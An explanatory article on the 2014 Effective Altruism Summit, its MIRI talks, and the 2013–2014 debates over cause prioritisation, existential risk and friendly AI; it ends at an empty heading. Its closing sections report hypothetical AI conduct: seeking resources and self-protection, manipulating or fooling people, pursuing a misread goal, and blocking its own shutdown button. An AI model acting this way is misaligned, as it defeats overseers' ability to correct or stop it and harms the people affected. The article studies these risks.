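# The 2014 Effective Altruism Summit and its talks on AI risk

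## What the 2014 Summit was, who ran it and what record survives

The 2014 Effective Altruism Summit was a conference in Berkeley, California, on 2 and 3 August. It was the second Summit; the first, a year earlier, had lasted a week. In 2014 a smaller gathering, the Retreat, took up most of the week before the conference. Leverage Research, a research group in the San Francisco Bay Area, ran both the Retreat and the 2014 Summit. Some of the speakers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studied how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI's four talks are the only ones from 2014 with known titles. In 2015 the conference series EA Global replaced the Summit.

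### Effective altruism in 2014

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then tries to do it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described it in *Effective altruism* (2013) as getting as much good as possible out of every dollar and every hour, which requires more of people than following a set of moral rules.

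People who agreed on that aim worked on very different problems. A week after the 2013 Summit, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, sorted them into four groups in *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (Muehlhauser, 2013). He ranked the groups roughly by size and visibility: poverty reduction, "meta" work such as career advice and building the movement, the far future, and animal suffering. Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problem areas like these to decide where money and work do the most good. It is a broader task than choosing between two malaria charities, which can both count deaths averted, because comparing malaria with AI risk means weighing a measured result against a judgement about something that has never happened.

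An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Muehlhauser wrote that many effective altruists value future people about as much as people alive now. Since the future could hold astronomical numbers of people, they conclude that nearly all the value at stake lies there. The view that an action should be judged mainly by its effects on the far future was called the long-run perspective, and later longtermism. People who hold it usually compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 10,000 lives, so it ranks above a project certain to save 1,000.

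Four organisations matter most to the story of the Summit. One was GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former investment analysts, founded in 2007. In mid-2013 it recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and GiveDirectly. GiveWell reported that its top charities received about $28 million through its recommendations in 2014, up from about $17 million in 2013. Its more exploratory arm, GiveWell Labs, worked with the foundation Good Ventures. On 20 August 2014, less than three weeks after the Summit, Karnofsky (2014) announced that arm's new name in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*.

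William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in Oxford in 2011. It was the umbrella organization for Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

MIRI, founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was older than either. It worked towards what it called friendly AI, a highly capable AI whose goals are safe and good for humans. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was its best-known researcher.

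Leverage Research, which Geoff Anders founded and led, is harder to classify. Muehlhauser put it among the "meta" groups. It ran the Summit, organised a network of student groups called THINK, and looked for mental techniques that might make altruists more effective. It also worked on Connection Theory, a psychological theory Anders had devised earlier. *Leverage Research: reviewing the basic facts* puts its spending between 2012 and 2016 at $2.02 million, and an associated institute's at another $310,000.

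### The week in 2013

The first Summit ran from 30 June to 6 July 2013 and looked more like an organised house party than a conference. Holly Morgan, who had helped start Giving What We Can, attended and wrote a blog post, *Effective Altruism Summit: Day 1*, about sharing a house with 75 other effective altruists, with a second house down the road for sleeping. The opening day had icebreakers and introductions from eight organisations, including MIRI and Leverage. In the evening, the philosopher Peter Singer spoke by Skype about building a movement. Morgan learned from his talk that effective altruists should avoid infighting and remember that new audiences do not think as they do.

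Peter Thiel, a technology investor who had funded some of the groups in the room, spoke on the second evening. According to Morgan, Thiel argued that the world needed new technology more than globalisation, because going "from 0 to 1" would yield more than copying existing useful inventions. Morgan, thinking of the number of animals that technological progress had put into factory farms, asked him why such progress was good at all. Thiel answered that moving resources from globalisation to technology would benefit everyone, including the developing world. AI does not come up in Morgan's short account.

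The first Summit included a talk on AI risk. On 2 July, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro spoke on "Positive Intelligent Technologies". *Effective Altruism Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2013) contains the slides and an abstract. According to the abstract, the talk was to cover the "basic rational drives" underlying intelligent systems and techniques for "promoting the good and preventing the bad", because such systems could have hugely positive or unexpectedly negative effects depending on their design.

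According to DPiepgrass in the forum thread *Did Peter Thiel give "the keynote address at an EA conference"?* (2022), Karnofsky was also a keynote speaker in 2013, along with Singer, Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky evidently discussed existential risk that week, at least in conversation. In a transcript from January 2014, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, Yudkowsky said that most of what he knew of Karnofsky's opinions on the subject came from the Summit.

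Muehlhauser was pleased to have seen every major strand of the movement in one place, and thanked Leverage for organising and hosting.

### Two events in 2014

For the second year, the organisers split the event in two. The Retreat would stay as small as the 2013 event, with time for long discussions and making friends, while the Summit became a weekend conference with room for more people. Ben Landau-Taylor's *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014) announced the plans on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and, in many cases, AI risk. Landau-Taylor wrote that, "more than ever," rationality and the reduction of existential risk were part of effective altruism. A parallel announcement for effective altruists at large is nearly identical but lacks that sentence. Leverage was recruiting among people who already worried about AI, and adjusted its pitch to suit them.

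The two announcements also disagree about whether the Retreat came before or after the Summit. The LessWrong post dates it from 27 July to 1 August, which is before the Summit, and the other version from 4 to 9 August, which is after. The earlier dates are better supported. Issa Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism* also gives them, but Rice took them from the LessWrong post, so the timeline is not independent evidence. A reply in the LessWrong thread is stronger evidence, because in it an organiser promised an after-party on the Sunday evening, 3 August. A closing party that night makes more sense if the Summit ended the programme than if a six-day retreat was about to begin. The 4 to 9 August dates could come from a first draft written before the plan changed. No report written afterwards settles the question.

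The organisers gave most of the practical facts in *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* (2014). They expected 175 people in Berkeley, more than twice as many as at the 2013 house, and called it the movement's largest gathering so far. A ticket cost $600, with discounts for anyone who could not afford it. Those who paid in full would help to cover the others, and none of the organisations involved would make a profit. When one reader asked whether $600 was a lot, another answered that most business and non-profit summits easily cost more than $2,000.

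The figure of 175 was a forecast that the organisers published while places were still open. No attendance count or programme has surfaced. The location is also somewhat unclear, because the title of the Summit's website, as Rice cites it, includes San Francisco. The 2013 website's title did too, although Omohundro spoke in Oakland that year. The organisers seem to have used "San Francisco" for the whole Bay Area, and Berkeley is the more specific location given.

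Attendance was by application. Someone who asked on LessWrong how much care to put into the form was told that space was limited and the organisers had to be "pretty selective". Another applicant was still waiting to hear after about six weeks. By July the Retreat was full, but the Summit had room, and the organisers particularly wanted newcomers who did not yet work on effective altruism full-time.

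They announced people from nine organisations, "and others":

- GiveWell and GiveDirectly, which worked on global poverty
- The Life You Can Save and Giving What We Can, which encouraged people to pledge part of their income
- 80,000 Hours, the career advisers
- MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, which both worked on existential risk
- the Center for Applied Rationality, which trained people in reasoning skills
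- Leverage itself

The list shows who the organisers expected, but it isn't evidence of how they divided stage time between poverty, AI and other topics.

### Who organised it

Leverage ran the 2014 Summit. MIRI (2014) named it as the organiser of both the Retreat and the Summit in a short post soon after the two events, and Leverage has counted both among its own work ever since. An acquaintance of its staff, writing from memory, said that Leverage alone was responsible for the 2013 and 2014 Summits and thought that the movement had underestimated the work involved.

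Evan Gaensbauer, a commenter in DPiepgrass's thread, gave a slightly different account, in which several organisations sponsored the two Summits and Leverage was the main sponsor. Gaensbauer did not name the others. The two recollections are compatible, since a sponsor may contribute money or its name without planning the event.

There is no evidence that CEA helped to organise the 2014 Summit. Its two main projects, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, were on the list of expected guests, so people connected to CEA probably attended. But CEA's own chronology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *CEA History*, has no entry for the Summit. Under 2014 it lists the Good Done Right conference and the launch of a research project on global priorities. EA Global appears under 2015, when *Save the date for EA Global in August* introduced the Summit's new name. An organisation listing its achievements has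 little reason to leave out a conference it helped to run, so the omission is some evidence that CEA was not an organiser, though it doesn't rule out informal help.

### What survives of the talks

Nearly everything known about the content of the 2014 events comes from MIRI's post. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky each gave two talks for MIRI, which also joined a panel and held "office hours" for anyone with questions. MIRI posted slides for three of the talks and marked the fourth, Yudkowsky's "Caring about Many Distant People in Strange Situations", as having none. It did not record which talks were at the Retreat and which were at the Summit. MIRI promised to add links if videos became available, but the post has none. No recording of a 2014 talk has been found, although someone may have one privately.

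Thiel probably spoke again in 2014. Rice lists him among the speakers and cites the Summit's website, but the website shows only whom the organisers expected. In 2022, two commenters in DPiepgrass's thread, Gaensbauer and one who signs as Ruby, also wrote that he had spoken at the 2014 Summit, and Gaensbauer called him the only keynote speaker. The subject of his talk is unknown. He made his argument about technology and globalisation in 2013, and there is no evidence that he repeated it in 2014.

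One more talk was at least planned. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Board of Directors Meeting* (2014), the minutes from 20 July, records that S. Greenberg, who joined the board that day, would speak at the Retreat for five to ten minutes about the charity's work. The minutes of the board's 24 August meeting, three weeks after the Summit, contain no report on the talk.

| Speaker | Talk | Event | What survives |
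|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Muehlhauser | "MIRI Intro" | Retreat or Summit | Slides |
| Luke Muehlhauser | "Steering the Future of AI" | Retreat or Summit | Slides |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | "Why We're Doing It and What MIRI is Doing" | Retreat or Summit | Slides |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | "Caring about Many Distant People in Strange Situations" | Retreat or Summit | Title only |
| MIRI staff | Panel, subject unknown | Retreat or Summit | A mention by MIRI |
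| Peter Thiel | Keynote, title unknown | Summit | A website listing and later recollections |
| S. Greenberg | Short talk on Animal Charity Evaluators | Retreat | A plan in the minutes |

Talks from Good Done Right are easy to mistake for Summit talks because that conference was also about effective altruism and took place the same summer. CEA hosted it at All Souls College, Oxford, from 7 to 9 July 2014. The speakers listed in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Call for Registration* included the philosophers Derek Parfit and Thomas Pogge, the development economist Rachel Glennerster, and Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill. Bostrom's "Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy" was a keynote there; the Future of Humanity Institute's *Invited Keynote Speaker* (2015) places it at a CEA conference in Oxford in July 2014. The catalogue entry for MacAskill (2014), *Effective altruism: the very idea*, gives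 All Souls College as the venue, so he almost certainly gave that talk at Good Done Right too.

The video of Karnofsky's keynote is from the 2013 Summit, but a reader could easily take it for a recording from August 2014. *List of Introductory EA Presentations* (Wildeford, 2014), from December 2014, labels it "Effective Altruism Summit" without giving a year. In the LessWrong thread about the 2014 Summit, before the event, one reader linked to videos from "last year's" event and recommended Karnofsky's keynote as a good introduction for newcomers. Another reader, who had followed GiveWell since 2009, had learned new things from it.

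## The argument in 2014 over whether existential risk should come first

Little survives of the 2014 Summit talks, but several people in the movement published transcripts, emails and blog posts that year in which they argued about cause prioritisation. None of these exchanges took place at the Summit, although most of the participants worked for organisations on its guest list.

Muehlhauser's four focus areas were poverty reduction, meta work, the far future and animal suffering. He did not claim that one of them mattered most, and wrote that many effective altruists worked on several because they were uncertain about both facts and values. He also pointed out that Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano differed from most people who cared about the far future. They thought that even if nearly all value lay there, nearer-term work such as reducing poverty might do more to secure that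 value than direct efforts would. People who agreed that the far future mattered enormously could therefore still give to different charities.

### The expected-value argument

The case for putting existential risk first has three premises. One is that future people count as much as people alive now. Extinction would prevent future people from existing rather than harm them, so the usual version also assumes that it is good for more happy people to exist.

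The next premise is that there could be very many future people. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that advanced technology could support a very large population across the reachable universe, so each year of delay in getting there means that a great many worthwhile lives are never lived. He concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should still care more about safety than speed, because extinction would lose the entire future and a delay only a small part of it.

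The last premise is that people can do something now to lower the risk. Given all three premises, even a tiny reduction in the risk has a huge expected value. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom ignored space colonisation and minds that run on computers, and still put the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ lives. On that estimate, reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). The philosopher David Thorstad opens "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" with this passage and argues that such estimates are inflated.

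The result depends heavily on the probability:

| Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved, if 10¹⁶ are at stake |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ (Bostrom's example) | 100 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 10,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 |

For a donor who could instead save 1,000 lives for certain, reducing existential risk is better only if the donation lowers the risk by more than 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion. Saving the 1,000 lives is therefore better if Bostrom's figure of 10⁻⁸ is more than 100,000 times too high, and nobody can measure probabilities that small. The example also includes no price, so a donor can't use it to work out what a given sum would achieve.

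A larger future lowers the threshold. With 10⁵⁰ lives at stake, roughly the number Karnofsky used in discussing the argument, a reduction of 10⁻⁴⁷ would match the 1,000 certain lives. Almost any probability above zero would then be enough, which was one of the things that bothered him.

### Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in January 2014

Yudkowsky recalled that when Karnofsky was asked about existential risk at the 2013 Summit, he said astronomical stakes could be an excuse not to evaluate charities like the Against Malaria Foundation. Yudkowsky was "rather shocked". On 16 January 2014, he and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky to find out what he thought, and Muehlhauser and colleagues published the transcript.

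Karnofsky favoured funding work on large disasters. When Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to address bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI, Karnofsky said it was less than Good Ventures had. But he preferred to talk about "global catastrophic risks", meaning events that would do unprecedented damage worldwide, whether or not they could kill everyone.

To explain why, he drew a graph of living standards and human control over the environment, which stayed flat for most of history and then shot up. He argued that nobody fully understands what caused the rise, so any disaster big enough to interrupt it might end it for good. Climate change, for example, could lead to a war. He therefore thought it silly to distinguish sharply between disasters that people could imagine killing everyone and those they couldn't.

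Yudkowsky replied that if one event has a 90% chance of permanently preventing a future among the stars and another has a 1% chance, the first is 90 times as bad. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate such chances well enough to use it. He drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, each with a large area for catastrophe and a thin slice for extinction, and Yudkowsky disputed neither. Muehlhauser still thought the choice of category mattered, because he believed GiveWell was spending time on catastrophic risks that had little bearing on the far future.

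The three disagreed more about how the future would unfold. Yudkowsky expected humanity's path, whether it ended well or badly, to pass through a point where "something weird happens", such as an AI rapidly improving itself. Karnofsky agreed that very general AI would probably be one of several big jumps, but he was much less confident that anyone could plan for it. He said that people who simply did good things had a strong track record, while those who tried to visualise where everything was going had a bad one.

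They also disagreed about whether economic growth helps. Karnofsky thought that a richer and more peaceful world would have more people free to notice unusual problems, and cited MIRI's existence as evidence. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worried that growth would speed up AI capabilities more than AI safety, because capabilities research is easier to divide among many people. According to MIRI's summary of the discussion, *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, the two men were much less sure of this than of their main beliefs about AI.

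Karnofsky complained that people treated Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" as proof that existential risk was the best cause, although Bostrom did not discuss whether others were already working on the problem. When Karnofsky criticised MIRI, its supporters answered that even a small chance of success was enough. He called this a version of Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky's name for an argument in which a large enough reward makes up for any improbability.

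Yudkowsky agreed with much of this. He said he had coined the term as a warning, and that once existential risk had enough funding, the next dollar should go elsewhere, perhaps to malaria. He reread Bostrom's paper over lunch and found nothing wrong in it, but could see why everyone now wished it had a caveat that charities focused on existential risk might not be the best way to protect the future. He also did not think his own case needed tiny probabilities, since he gave AI more than a 50% chance of being decisive. That answers only part of the objection, because a danger can be very likely while the chance that a particular donation averts it remains tiny.

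Karnofsky had two deeper objections to the expected-value argument. He doubted that value rises in proportion to population, and compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He wanted very much to clean off the dirt, which stood for present suffering, but was unsure how much better a larger painting would be. A happy civilisation of astronomical size might be only three times as valuable as one of seven billion people. He also refused to favour a worldview just because it involved the largest number. If two worldviews seemed equally plausible, he gave them something closer to equal weight.

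Yudkowsky answered with the example of a lottery ticket that pays its buyer a dollar but has a one-in-100,000 chance of costing somebody else a million dollars. Each ticket does $10 of expected harm for $1 of benefit, yet he thought that people who followed Karnofsky's method would buy every one. Karnofsky disagreed because he treated robust probabilities differently from guesses. His reply works well for a lottery with known odds but helps less with a new technology, where the risk may be real even though nobody has the data to estimate it robustly.

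Yudkowsky also thought someone could use Karnofsky's resistance to thought experiments to defend giving to the local symphony orchestra instead of to the poor. Karnofsky admitted this was possible. He said he had more evidence about poverty, including what he had seen in Africa, and that arguments about astronomical numbers of lives had not yet convinced him. If they did, he expected to shift somewhat towards AI and the far future, but not to change GiveWell's work enormously.

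Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky had asked whether their different views of AI might explain the whole disagreement. Karnofsky, who thought very general AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well, said it was possible. The three continued by email, and in February Muehlhauser announced an edited version in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky about Future-Oriented Philanthropy* (2014).

### Beckstead's version of the argument

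Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had written a dissertation on the importance of the far future, thought the case did not need some of the premises Karnofsky disliked. On 6 August, three days after the Summit, he set out his version of it in a post for the Global Priorities Project, a research group connected with CEA.

Beckstead kept the first half of the astronomical waste argument, that humanity's future influence may be vast, so its expected value is vast, so what matters most is to make the most of humanity's long-term potential. The standard version then concludes that the best actions are those that most reduce existential risk, but Beckstead replaced these with actions that improve humanity's "development trajectory". Such actions include preventing extinction, but also making life better for everyone who comes later, for example by preventing lasting inequality after the arrival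 of advanced AI.

This version can appeal to people with "person-affecting" views, who believe that causing someone to exist cannot benefit that person and is not important. Beckstead used an example from Derek Parfit in which a community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves people much worse off for many centuries after that. The choice also changes who is born, so none of those later people would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. Most people still think it should have conserved them.

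Beckstead then proposed a Principle of Scale, under which ensuring a better life for N people is, other things being equal, N times as good as ensuring it for one. He noted that Karnofsky had similarly written of wanting to be someone who would pay $1 for a robust 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N was.

The post is a reasonable answer to the painting analogy, since it does not depend on making the painting bigger. It does not address Karnofsky's doubts about prediction. Beckstead said he was leaving out robust probabilities and the long-term effects of doing good now, though he considered those questions more important than the moral philosophy.

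On 18 August he published an email conversation with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser from earlier in the year, in which Karnofsky had responded to the same idea. Karnofsky wrote that if making the future 1% better was so valuable, that seemed to favour broad improvements, perhaps including malaria nets, over preventing extinction. Yudkowsky asked how malaria nets would make the long-term future 1% better. Karnofsky suggested that a better-off world might handle the "something weird" transition better, but said he hadn't thought about it much. Beckstead agreed that his version of the idea gave more support to broad improvements. That version made it easier to accept the far future as a priority, but harder to argue that existential risk should come first.

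Karnofsky also suggested that astronomical numbers made little practical difference. He thought that valuing the prevention of extinction as much as saving five times the world's population would lead to most of the same conclusions. Beckstead at first replied that on this view it would obviously be foolish to build refuges where people could survive a disaster, but he changed his mind after doing the calculation. With ten billion people alive, preventing extinction would be worth 50 billion lives. If the risk of extinction was 1%, and a $1 billion refuge removed a thousandth of that risk, the refuge would save 500,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each.

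Beckstead doubted that a real refuge would work that well. But his calculation shows that the case for reducing extinction risk does not depend on there being 10¹⁶ future lives, if the effect on the risk is large enough. Whether a refuge would remove a thousandth of the risk depends on facts about disasters and refuges, which no theory of population ethics can settle.

Karnofsky said in the emails that he gave the far-future model moderate weight and capped its influence. In a blog post that July, he wrote that he saw no obvious flaw in Bostrom's reasoning, but that it relied on specific predictions about a distant future, supported by little except speculation.

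The 2014 Summit has no documented talk on cause prioritisation, although the title of Yudkowsky's "Caring about Many Distant People in Strange Situations" suggests a related subject. That summer, Beckstead spoke on how a long-run perspective can help with choosing causes, and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt spoke on prioritising under uncertainty. However, Stafforini's *Good Done Right* lists both talks at the Oxford conference. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) told the same audience that he was building on some of Beckstead's ideas.

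### How many people supported each cause

In May 2014 two volunteer groups, .impact and Charity Science, released a survey of the movement. Hurford, Reese and colleagues reported in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* that 2,408 people opened the survey and 1,146 answered the question of whether they could be described, "however loosely", as effective altruists. The analysis covers the 813 who said yes. They could choose as many causes as they liked.

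| Cause | Supporters | Share of the 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 579 | 71% |
| Meta work | 422 | 52% |
| Rationality | 411 | 51% |
| Cause prioritisation | 345 | 42% |
| Existential risk from AI | 332 | 41% |
| Environmentalism | 317 | 39% |
| Other existential risks | 301 | 37% |
| Animals | 296 | 36% |
| Politics | 291 | 36% |
| Other far-future concerns | 233 | 29% |

In total, 441 people, or 54%, supported at least one of the three far-future options. Support for existential risk was therefore common, but the survey had no question about who would put it first. Donations are a slightly better guide to people's priorities. In 2013, 211 respondents gave to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI, which was fourth by number of donors, behind GiveWell's three recommended charities.

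Hurford and colleagues warned that their sample might not represent the movement. They had no list of effective altruists to draw from, so they spread the survey through LessWrong, Facebook and mailing lists, including those of MIRI, Leverage and the 2013 Summit. GiveWell and CEA did not distribute it. As a check, the team wrote to 200 randomly chosen members of the main Facebook group. The answers were similar to those in the main sample, but only 28 people replied.

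The most likely bias is towards existential risk, because so many respondents came through LessWrong. According to the report's main text, LessWrong readers supported existential risk more than others did, but according to a passage in the appendix, the difference was not significant. The figures fit the main text better, since 45.5% of those who came through LessWrong supported existential risk work, compared with 40.0% of those from the Facebook group and 33.9% of the team's personal contacts. Even in the LessWrong group, 65.6% supported poverty work, so poverty's lead is probably real.

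The newest comparable survey, from 2024, had about 1,850 respondents. Ballan reported in February 2026, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, that around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and around 70% said the same of global health and poverty. Slightly more chose AI risks as the single top priority (35%) than global health and poverty (30%). On average, respondents would give 36.6% of the movement's resources to near-term work for humans, 35.0% to longtermist causes and 24.3% to near-term work for animals. The most engaged respondents would give 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term work for humans.

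The percentages from the 2014 and 2024 surveys can't be compared directly, because the first survey counted supporters and the second collected ratings. But the order of causes clearly changed, partly because people changed their minds. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of respondents had switched cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks.

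Agreement with the long-run perspective only partly explains AI's rise. Respondents in 2024 were neutral on average about whether effects on the very long-term future matter most, but they were split into two camps. Those who agreed tended to rate AI risks higher, but AI was rated so highly overall that some people must support work on it for other reasons.

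## MIRI's talks on artificial intelligence

MIRI listed its four talks after the 2014 events but did not summarise any of them.

Muehlhauser gave the talks "MIRI Intro" and "Steering the Future of AI". An article that he and Bostrom published that spring describes humans as the agents "steering the future", a phrase similar to the second title. The talk may have covered the same material as the article, but the similar wording is only weak evidence of that.

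One of Yudkowsky's talks was "Why We're Doing It and What MIRI is Doing". In October 2013, Karnofsky had asked him and Muehlhauser almost the same question, and MIRI published an edited transcript. Yudkowsky answered that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of friendly AI on its own, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". It would gather people who could work through the theoretical problems, raise money to fund them, and hold research workshops. Muehlhauser added that technical research attracted more capable people than strategy research did, and more interest from academics. Yudkowsky may have given a different answer in his August 2014 talk.

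Nothing is known about the content of his other talk, "Caring about Many Distant People in Strange Situations", or of MIRI's panel and office hours.

MIRI's post about the talks referred readers to two of its earlier essays, "Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism" and "Why MIRI?". The account of MIRI's argument below is based on those essays and on Muehlhauser and Bostrom's article, not on the slides.

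### The friendly AI argument

Muehlhauser sketched the case in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), less than a month before the first Summit. He included a five-step version that Beckstead had suggested, though not necessarily endorsed:

1. The future of humanity is, roughly speaking, all that matters.
2. How machine intelligence develops will affect that future far more than anything else.
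3. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do that.
5. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of friendly AI research.

The opening premise comes from the expected-value argument for existential risk. To explain why AI might matter more than anything else, Muehlhauser compared it to a probe sent to colonise distant solar systems before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach. People on Earth can affect those systems only by changing what is in the probe. Similarly, if superintelligent machines shape everything that follows, people today can affect the far future mainly through the values they build into those machines.

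Muehlhauser thought the most dubious premise was that friendly AI research was the best way to help. He thought research on strategy, better technological forecasting, or spreading effective altruism might do more. He was also less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build a friendly AI itself. When they updated MIRI's bylaws in early 2013, they compromised on a mission statement that allowed this only "as necessary".

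In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) explained why machines might take control of the future. They described human intelligence as an evolutionary accident, far below the limits set by physics. They saw reason to expect computers, which already outperformed people at arithmetic and chess, to improve similarly in general reasoning. A machine would not have to be conscious to pursue its goals more effectively than people pursue theirs.

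They gave two reasons why the change could be sudden. One was "computing overhang". If computers kept getting cheaper while nobody knew how to write the software for general intelligence, there would be enough hardware to run a vast number of copies once somebody wrote it. The other was that an AI as good as its makers at designing AI could improve itself, and the improved version could make further improvements. People might be no more able to negotiate with the resulting AI than chimpanzees are with people.

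Such a machine would steer the future towards its own goals. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected nearly all possible goals to be dangerous, because an AI can achieve almost anything more easily if it protects itself, acquires resources and becomes more intelligent. Omohundro's talk at the 2013 Summit covered similar drives. An AI whose only goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in pure mathematics, would still seek the resources that people need to live, and it would realise that people would try to stop it.

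Muehlhauser and Bostrom then replied to several objections. They argued that confining the AI, for example by denying it internet access, would require humans to outwit something smarter than themselves, and that a less cautious team would probably soon build its own. Greater intelligence would not make an AI more moral, they said, because an AI can use intelligence to pursue any goal. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that it might be selfish to insist on human values forever, since each generation gives way to the next. They answered that even people willing to be replaced would have to work hard to ensure that their successors did something more worthwhile than calculate the digits of pi.

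They accepted that it would be a mistake to give machines all of today's values. If the ancient Greeks had given machines their values, the machines might have preserved slavery. A better approach might be to have an AI work out what people would value if they were wiser and knew more.

In *Why MIRI?*, MIRI (2014) argued for starting early because it expected AI smarter than humans in the second half of the century, "if not sooner", and thought the mathematics could take several decades. It estimated that perhaps fewer than five people in the world worked on friendly AI full-time. One more researcher could therefore make a large difference, but only if this kind of research helped, which was the premise Muehlhauser doubted most.

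The article also moves too quickly from a machine that reasons very well to one that pursues a single goal without limit, and MIRI's critics were not convinced that a machine that did the first would also do the second.

### The objections of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky and two scientists from Stanford: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Karnofsky began by saying that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told each other that MIRI had a bad strategy, but that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements after all five had approved it.

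Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could make an AI robust, and that methods based on logic were unlikely to produce human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees only under the conditions in which a system was tested, and those conditions would change when the system became superintelligent. He imagined an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first it can do so only by making people happy, and it behaves well in 10,000 trials. Once it is powerful enough to make smiley faces directly, it covers the world with them.

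Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei said it had a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood the difference between happiness and a smiley face all along, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had seen only its behaviour and not its goal. An AI with false beliefs will make bad predictions and can correct those beliefs, but it will find nothing in its experience to show that its goal is wrong. This is a good answer to the charge that a dangerous AI would have to be stupid, though it does not show that developers are likely to give an AI such a goal.

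Steinhardt then suggested that an AI would need to understand what people really want to predict what they will do. The remaining task would be to connect that understanding to its actions. Yudkowsky doubted that the AI would form the right concept. To manipulate people, it would need to know what makes them agree to things, including all the ways to fool them, but it would have no reason to work out what they would want without their biases.

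Karnofsky's main objection was that MIRI was working on the problem too early. He expected people to develop "tool" AI first, like a far more capable Google Maps, which would suggest plans and leave people to decide whether to follow them. He thought such tools would make the hard problems of friendly AI easier to solve. Yudkowsky feared there would not be enough time, and that people would follow plans they did not understand. Someone might ask for a facility to help cure malaria and get a design that included a small, dangerous AI labelled a "malaria curing efficiency modulator".

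Amodei thought people would notice, because they could have the system print out its internal state and its predictions. Yudkowsky answered that the printout might be too hard to follow. He thought people could eventually build a question-answering system with no goals, but that it would take 50 years longer than building a friendly AI.

Amodei concluded that the "linchpin" of the debate was how hard it would be to make an AI's reasoning transparent. Yudkowsky agreed that if friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. But he thought developers had always looked first for methods that worked, and only then tried to understand them. In the same discussion he said neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt was right, but the later success of neural networks fits Yudkowsky's point about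 transparency, since developers got them to work long before anyone could explain much of what went on inside them.

They also disagreed about who should do the research. Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and needed a whole academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky would have liked that, but he could not see how everyone could learn to build a friendly AI without someone building an unfriendly one five years earlier. He also complained that people who proposed ways to make AI safe rarely looked for flaws in their own ideas the way computer security experts do. Karnofsky thought this was because they did not yet take the subject seriously, and expected it to change once good academics worked on it.

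Near the end, Yudkowsky posed the problem of designing an AI that has no incentive to disable its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested having the AI pursue its goal under a fixed rule that it must stop when it receives a certain signal. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI trying to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks can't do so after it has been switched off, so it would obey the rule but also put a hand in front of the button to prevent the signal. Steinhardt agreed that it would, and said researchers needed to solve other problems first.

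In a follow-up conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that cultural distance might be a bigger obstacle to getting other researchers interested than the difficulty of the argument. He would have started with the harm that badly engineered software can do and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, but not everyone liked this framing.

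### What *Superintelligence* added

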